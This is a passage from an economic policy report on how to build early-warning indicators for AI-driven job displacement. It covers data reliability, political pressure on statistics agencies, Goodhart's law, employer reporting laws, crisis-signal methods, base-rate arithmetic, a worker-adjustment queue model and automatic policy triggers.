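Companies that sell payroll services or advertise jobs produce labour-market data as a by-product. They can change their methods or withdraw the data for commercial reasons, without intending to mislead. In the summer of 2022, ADP suspended its monthly jobs report to rebuild its method, and anyone who had calibrated a model to the old series had to recalibrate it.

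ADP also used to give the Federal Reserve anonymised weekly payroll data. It stopped in 2025, soon after a Fed governor cited the data in a speech. The Fed lost this fast source just before that autumn's federal shutdown halted official data releases.

Companies can also restrict access to online text, as Reddit did in 2023 when it limited bulk access to its posts and began charging heavy users. Researchers who want to test whether discussion on Reddit still predicts job postings now depend on the company's terms. A long contract that guarantees access and notice of changes would reduce this risk, but a data company can refuse to sign one, go bankrupt or lose the customers who made its sample useful.

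### Governments

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The commissioner does not produce the estimates and normally sees them only when they are complete.

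Her deputy took over as acting commissioner. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the agency, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. If anything, later revisions made the weak report look too optimistic.

There is no sign that officials have altered the figures since. A government would be unlikely to invent the job losses that the agency reported for November 2026. But pressure could still do less visible damage. A commissioner who fears dismissal might postpone a new series on AI and jobs, or describe a worrying result more cautiously. Budget cuts can also weaken a series without anyone altering its figures.

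A government can manipulate an indicator outright, as Argentina's did with inflation. In 2007 it replaced senior staff responsible for the consumer price index, and official inflation then averaged about 8% a year until 2011. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites over the same period and found inflation of around 20%. The government also fined private consultancies that published higher estimates.

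An outsider could check Argentina's inflation because shops display their prices. Employment is harder to check, because ADP's adjusted job counts would partly reflect any falsified tax records.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it is used as a target. An indicator is useful because it usually moves with something that is hard to observe. Once money depends on the indicator, people look for the cheapest way to move it, which is rarely to change what it is meant to track. If the government taxed layoffs caused by AI, an employer could avoid the tax by keeping the workers or by reporting the layoffs as restructuring.

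The temptation grows with the amount at stake. Let T be the tax on each automated job, p the chance that the government catches an employer who hides the cause, and F the penalty if it does. Hiding the cause pays when

T > p × F

If the tax is $10,000 per job and the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 per job to deter an employer who cares only about money. If the government only publishes the figures, an honest report risks no more than some embarrassment, so a much smaller penalty is enough. New York's experience suggests that even embarrassment can keep employers from reporting when the duty to report is weak.

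Two bills in Congress would link money to AI or to the labour market. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes one, which would create a fund for workers paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. If such a law measured the benefit by AI use or AI-related layoffs, companies would have a reason to relabel both, and researchers could no longer rely on either as an indicator.

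A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). This trigger would be harder to game because no employer can noticeably move the national unemployment rate, and a household's survey answers don't affect its own benefits. The pressure would instead fall on the statistical agency, because a tenth of a percentage point, well within the survey's margin of error, could decide whether the government spent billions of dollars.

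### When people act on the warning

People can also change an indicator by believing a forecast and acting on it. TechEquity cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% about a year earlier. Some of them will presumably choose different degrees or jobs as a result.

Suppose a widely reported forecast that AI will replace programmers leads 20% fewer students to train for the job, and firms hire everyone who graduates. The number of programmers starting work falls by 20%, and after a few years employment of young programmers does too. The payroll data would seem to confirm the forecast, even if AI had replaced nobody. Pay and vacancies can help to distinguish this from a fall in demand for programmers. If fewer students graduate, firms compete for them, so pay should rise and vacancies should take longer to fill. If firms need fewer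 programmers, pay should fall and vacancies should fill faster.

Employers may respond less than students. Frank and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which employers had underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. Those who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead. This is some evidence against a self-fulfilling hiring freeze, although employers might not keep to their stated plans, particularly if rivals began to cut staff.

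Headlines could also affect nowcasts. The Chicago Fed's unemployment model uses consumer surveys, and people who have read about AI layoffs may say jobs are harder to find before their local job market has changed. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If it leads a government to pay for retraining and most of the affected workers find other jobs, the unemployment figures will make the warning look like a false alarm.

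### Making employers report

Legislators have mostly responded to distorted reporting by requiring employers to disclose more. Connecticut now asks employers whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change, Giella reports. California will require a similar disclosure, and the state must publish a quarterly summary. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) points out that the law leaves coverage thresholds and penalties unchanged. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would cover AI's effects on hiring as well as layoffs, the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports. In late August, its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

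| Measure | Who reports | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York layoff-notice question | Employers filing mass-layoff notices | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers filing mass-layoff notices | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Employers making mass layoffs, relocations or terminations because of AI or other automation | Signed September 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
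| New York AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 employees, once a year | Passed June 2026; unsigned in late August |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and federal agencies | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI developers and users that volunteer | Introduced in the Senate, April 2026 |

Legally requiring employers to report why they cut jobs doesn't ensure that they answer accurately. Payroll tax records are reliable because they can be checked. For example, an employer that leaves a worker out may be caught when that worker claims benefits. No comparable record shows why a job disappeared. If sales fell in the same year that an employer bought an AI system, even the employer may not be sure of the reason.

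An auditor could still catch the crudest cases. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the data company Lightcast think a layoff plan citing AI must name the work that AI changes. An auditor could check a year later whether AI was doing that work or the firm had hired contractors for it. As a precedent, until 2022 the Department of Labor investigated whether imports had contributed to a layoff before it approved special assistance for the workers. Such investigations are slow, so audits would not speed up a warning. They would mainly discourage false reports and correct the record.

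California could make an easier check from July 2027, because the department that will receive employers' explanations also processes unemployment claims. If a company said AI had replaced its customer-service staff but most of the claims came from its warehouse workers, the department would have reason to question the company's explanation.

### The voluntary Senate bill

The Workforce Transparency Act, which OpenAI supports, would collect data on AI use instead of employers' explanations. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced it on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions that day (U.S. Senate, *Workforce Transparency Act*, 2026). The Department of Labor would publish the data for researchers, businesses and governments (Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*,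 2026).

The data would include which tasks people use AI for, where they use it and how this changes over time. Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) explains that participants could submit up to two years of past data and would then report regularly. The government could compare new readings with the past data. Having several developers report would also reduce the dependence on data from Claude's users.

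Companies can distort the published total because they choose whether to report. Suppose three developers each report 100 million automated tasks in the first year. In the second year, two report 110 million each, while the third's total doubles to 200 million and it stops reporting to avoid bad publicity. The published total falls from 300 million to 220 million, although the true total has risen to 420 million. Comparing only the companies that reported in both years would show a rise, but of 10% rather than the true 40%.

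Mandatory reporting would close that gap, but companies would probably share less detail and work harder to define terms in their favor. A compromise would require a few simple totals from every large developer and leave detailed reporting voluntary. Even complete usage data would not show whether a customer had cut jobs. To find that out, the government would have to link the usage data to employers' payroll tax records, which the developers do not control.

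## How should indicators be combined into an alarm, and how much warning is needed?

Any single indicator can be noisy, late or distorted, so a warning system for displacement would probably combine several. Economists have the most experience doing this for financial crises, using data from many countries.

### The signals approach

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed the signals approach, the best-known method. A currency crisis is a sharp fall in a currency's value or in the reserves that a central bank uses to defend it. The method tracks several monthly series, such as exports, that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. When one crosses its threshold, that counts as a signal that a crisis may come within 24 months.

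To choose the threshold, the researchers sort past months into four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

They try many thresholds and keep the one with the lowest ratio of false to true signals:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of quiet months with a false signal by the share of pre-crisis months with a true one. A series with a ratio of 1 or more is useless, because it signals at least as often in quiet times as before a crisis. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) calculated ratios of 0.25 for the price-adjusted exchange rate relative to its trend, 0.60 for export growth and 1.59 for share prices.

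Each country's threshold for an indicator is a percentile of that indicator's past values there, so a fall in share prices that is normal in one country can count as a signal in another. A warning system for AI-driven automation could likewise set a separate threshold for each occupation, since employment fluctuates more in some than in others.

Choosing thresholds by this ratio gives little weight to missed crises. A threshold that catches 80% of pre-crisis months and gives false signals in 10% of quiet months has a ratio of 0.125. A stricter threshold that catches 10% and gives false signals in 1% has a lower ratio, 0.10, so it would be chosen even though it misses 90% of pre-crisis months.

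Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, compared four ways to combine the signals. The simplest was to count them. The most accurate was to weight each signal by the inverse of its series' noise-to-signal ratio, so a series with a ratio of 0.25 gets a weight of 4 and one with a ratio of 0.5 gets 2. These weights ignore overlap between series. In a labour-market version, job postings, hires and employment of young workers would each count in full, although all three fall when firms hire less.

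### How the systems did on new crises

Berg and Pattillo tested what the weighted index would have shown before the Asian crisis of 1997, using thresholds based on earlier data. The index gives a probability of crisis, and the table shows the results for two alarm levels.

| | Alarm above 50% | Alarm above 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-crisis months caught | 5 of 122 | 31 of 122 |
| False alarms | 1 of 6 alarms | 52 of 83 alarms |
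| Chance of a crisis after an alarm | 83% | 37% |
| Chance of a crisis without an alarm | 26% | 24% |

At the lower level, the system missed three-quarters of the pre-crisis months and 63% of its alarms were false, but it was still better than guessing. Berg and Pattillo also tested two other models, which gave no useful forecasts.

Kaminsky's results for the same crisis are more favourable. By 1997 the estimated probability of a currency crisis had reached about 100% in Thailand, 80% in the Philippines and 70% in Malaysia. But it barely changed in Indonesia, which also had a crisis. Across all the currency crises in Kaminsky's sample, the number of signals rose only slightly in the 24 months before the crisis, so the count was a poor guide to timing.

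The International Monetary Fund has tracked several such models since 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) found that one long-horizon model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two short-horizon private-sector models generally did poorly.

The crisis of 2008 was harder to predict. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) tested more than 60 possible causes in 107 countries to explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others. Only the size of the earlier rise in share prices reliably predicted severity. Giving a real warning would have been harder still, because Rose and Spiegel already knew when the crisis had happened.

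Frankel and Saravelos (2012) had more success in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, finding that a country's foreign reserves in 2007 helped predict whether the crisis would hit it. They think their results were stronger partly because they dated the crisis from late 2008 to early 2009, while earlier studies used annual data.

According to Beutel (2018), conventional statistical models fitted to earlier data would have predicted the banking crises of 2007–08 in many countries. The main predictors were credit growth, asset-price booms and external imbalances. But by 2018 economists knew that credit and house prices had mattered in 2008, which made it easier to choose the right variables.

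### How likely is an alarm to be true?

Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that rapid displacement has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and that an indicator catches 80% of cases but gives a false alarm in 10% of quiet years. Over 1,000 years, displacement would happen in 50, and the indicator would catch 40 of them. It would also give 95 false alarms in the 950 quiet years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

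The noise-to-signal ratio gives the same answer more directly:

odds after an alarm = odds before ÷ noise-to-signal ratio

Here the ratio is 0.125, so an alarm multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19.

People who disagree about how likely rapid displacement is will also disagree about how much to trust the alarm. Someone who starts from a yearly chance of 1% should put the probability that the alarm is correct at about 7%, while someone who starts from 20% should put it at 67%.

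The invented indicator is also much better than the currency-crisis system in Berg and Pattillo's test, where the ratio was about 0.61 at the lower alarm level. In that sample, 27% of months fell in the two years before a crisis, which raised the share of the system's alarms that were true. With the same ratio and a 5% yearly chance of displacement, only 8% of alarms would be true.

A second indicator can help a lot, depending on why the two give false alarms. The table continues the invented example with two equally good indicators.

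| Rule | Cases caught | False alarms in quiet years | Chance that an alarm is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| Both, with a common cause of false alarms | 64% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, a common cause such as high interest rates makes both indicators give false alarms together in 5% of quiet years, which removes most of the benefit of the second indicator.

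In 2022, job postings, unemployment risk and young workers' employment were all worsening in occupations exposed to AI around the time interest rates began to rise. An alarm that required any two of these indicators to worsen could have gone off because of a single shock, without independent confirmation.

An alarm would work better if it combined indicators that go wrong for different reasons, such as hiring and the volume of automated AI use. High interest rates can reduce hiring but are unlikely to increase automated use, while a popular new AI product can increase automated use without reducing hiring. The alarm could go off only when hiring has fallen most in the occupations where automated use has grown most.

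An alarm that requires both signals misses more cases and has to wait for the slower indicator. A government could therefore use two levels of alarm. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worth taking when the chance of displacement is above 10%, so one indicator is enough. A $5 billion measure that would prevent the same harm is worth taking only when the chance is above 50%, which in this example requires two independent indicators.

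### Fixing the rules in advance

Kaminsky's sample contained 76 currency crises, but there are no past cases of rapid displacement by AI. Groups A and C in the first table are therefore empty. Economists can use past data to estimate how often an indicator gives false alarms, but they have to simulate the cases it should catch. For instance, they could take employment data from 2015 to 2019, remove 5% of the jobs in exposed occupations over a year, and see how soon the alarm goes off.

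With so few cases, researchers can easily find a rule that fits the past by luck. Berg and Pattillo warn of this danger when researchers search through many possible predictors of a small number of crises. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing their rule before the new data arrive.

The rule needs a numerical definition of the event. Kaminsky and colleagues counted a crisis when an index of currency depreciation and reserve losses was more than three standard deviations above its average. For displacement, the event might be a rise of 1 percentage point, lasting six months, in the gap between the unemployment rates of AI-exposed workers and a comparison group. The rule should also specify the exposure index, the comparison group and the starting date, since each can change the result.

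A fixed rule will become outdated as AI changes. Researchers could run a revised version alongside the original, so everyone can see whether an alarm depends on the revision.

### Testing on past shocks

The recessions of 2001 and 2008 are useful tests for false alarms. An alarm based only on young workers' relative losses in exposed industries would have gone off falsely in both, since those losses were about as large then as now. Requiring that GDP also be growing would prevent some of these false alarms, but others could still occur early in a recovery, because hiring stayed weak after output began to grow again. The requirement would also block a true alarm if AI displaced workers during a recession.

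Researchers could test whether an alarm catches real displacement by applying it to Chinese import competition. They would replace each industry's AI exposure with its exposure to Chinese imports and run the alarm on the figures as first published. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's study of the resulting job losses, the best known, appeared in 2013, more than a decade after China joined the World Trade Organization, so an alarm in 2004 would have been very useful. An alarm in 2001 would be harder to attribute to imports because the United States was in recession that year.

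Passing a few such tests would not show that an alarm is accurate. An alarm that never went off falsely in 20 years could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14% a year (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if the alarm also caught 80% of cases and displacement had a 5% chance of occurring each year, only 23% of its warnings would be correct.

### How quickly can workers adjust?

The warning time that a government needs depends partly on how quickly displaced workers can move into other jobs. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this as a queue. AI eventually automates 35% of work, and only the speed varies. Displaced workers wait to retrain and find new jobs, and some give up and leave the labour force. The number who complete the move each year is

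M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish without congestion. Levy Yeyati estimates ρ at 1.26 a year from federal training records, which implies that people would take about nine and a half months on average to finish without congestion. The main scenario sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce. The average time to finish is then about a year if 1% of the workforce is in the queue, and almost four years if 10% is.

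The model also needs an estimate of how many people give up looking for work. In the slow scenario, Levy Yeyati sets this share at 8%, based on a January 2024 CPS supplement with 1,425 displaced workers. Research on longer unemployment benefits provides an estimate of how much more likely people are to give up when looking becomes less worthwhile.

The table compares two speeds of adoption. The peak displacement rate in the fast scenario and its timing follow from the model's equations.

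| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement per year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Time from 10% adoption to the peak | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, with half the capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that these outweigh the extra costs if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who stop working. If only market output is counted, the required gain is 12.0%. Estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, imply gains of about 4% to 9%. Doubling the capacity would lower the 7.2% threshold to 3.4%, so preparation could matter as much as slowing adoption.

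Nobody has measured this capacity, which is the model's main weakness. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that AI will automate 35% of work. If the share is 25% instead, the required productivity gain falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. The model is therefore stronger evidence that speed matters than it is for any estimate of how many people would leave the labour force.

### How long does a response take?

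Governments can extend unemployment benefits fairly quickly. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most US states. Senator Bennet's office (2024) explains that a permanent programme adds 13 to 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. Congress has also passed emergency extensions during recessions. It did so in 2008, about six months after the recession began, and in 2020, about two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

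Longer benefits give people more time to retrain and a reason to keep looking for work. Levy Yeyati uses research by the economist Robert Valletta on people who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. About 9.3% of them left the labour force each month, and ten more weeks of benefits reduced this by half a percentage point. Even without a queue, retraining in the model takes about 41 weeks on average. Benefits extended by 13 to 20 weeks would roughly cover that, but not a four-year wait.

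Expanding training takes longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) estimates that building up training capacity and funding better unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work. The main federal workforce programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, so even a tenfold expansion would reach fewer than 400,000 people a year. The model's main scenario has room for about 4.5 million people in a workforce of 170 million, although this includes people who find new jobs without formal training.

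If expanding training takes two years, a government in the slow scenario could start five years after adoption reached 10% and still finish before displacement peaked. In the fast scenario, it would have to start within about two months of adoption reaching 10%. Displacement would already be 3.2% of the workforce a year at that point, which is more than the main scenario's capacity. An alarm based on unemployment would probably come too late to prevent a queue, particularly given the detection delay. To be ready in time, the government would have to start on weaker evidence, such as growth in automated AI use.

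### Policies that start automatically

A government can save time by passing a law in advance that takes effect when a published figure crosses a threshold. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from August 2026 that would tax large AI companies at rates that rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. Before any increase, the tax would be 2% of the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more. The money would pay for a new agency to create jobs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

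*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a bill with a higher threshold. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes support that expands as AI causes more disruption. This support includes wage insurance, which usually tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Unemployment above 5% | Higher tax on AI companies to fund jobs |
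| Senator Schatz's draft | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | A response across the whole government |
| Senator Wyden's benefits bill | A jump in unemployment | Benefits for up to 52 weeks |
| OpenAI's proposal | Disruption from AI above thresholds still to be defined | Cash, training and wage insurance |

The first two triggers could miss serious displacement among office workers. In Anthropic's "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment rises by three percentage points among the most exposed quarter of workers. That would raise the national rate by only 0.75 points, from 4.0% in November 2026 to 4.75%, which is below both thresholds. A trigger based on the size of the rise, like the Sahm rule, would detect this, but the Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 2024.

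A trigger based on benefit claims could miss a rise in unemployment. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026.

None of the three triggers based on unemployment can show whether AI caused the rise in unemployment. This matters little for unemployment benefits, because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need the money too. It matters more for a tax on AI, which would rise in any deep recession.

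OpenAI's trigger would try to identify AI's effects, but that could exclude people who need help. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's idea of tying some support to displacement in particular industries. It compares this to the restrictive rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. OnLabor's *How trade displacement history can prepare for AI displacement now* says Congress let that programme expire in June 2022, and suggests creating an equivalent for AI or making its benefits universal.

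The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case for relying on ordinary unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state and responds to many kinds of shock. This insurance would still do little for graduates who cannot find a first job.

Automatic triggers also reduce the government's discretion. Officials might know that a rise in unemployment comes from a strike or a faulty survey, but the law would still require them to act. A fixed threshold gives people a reason to influence the figure measured against it.

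False alarms cost more for some policies than for others. Extending unemployment benefits by mistake costs little when unemployment is low, because few people stay on benefits long enough to use the extension. A new training centre costs money whether or not anyone needs it, and it takes so long to build that governments have to start before a threshold is reached and before they know how much capacity they will need. Automatic triggers are therefore better suited to benefits than to training capacity.
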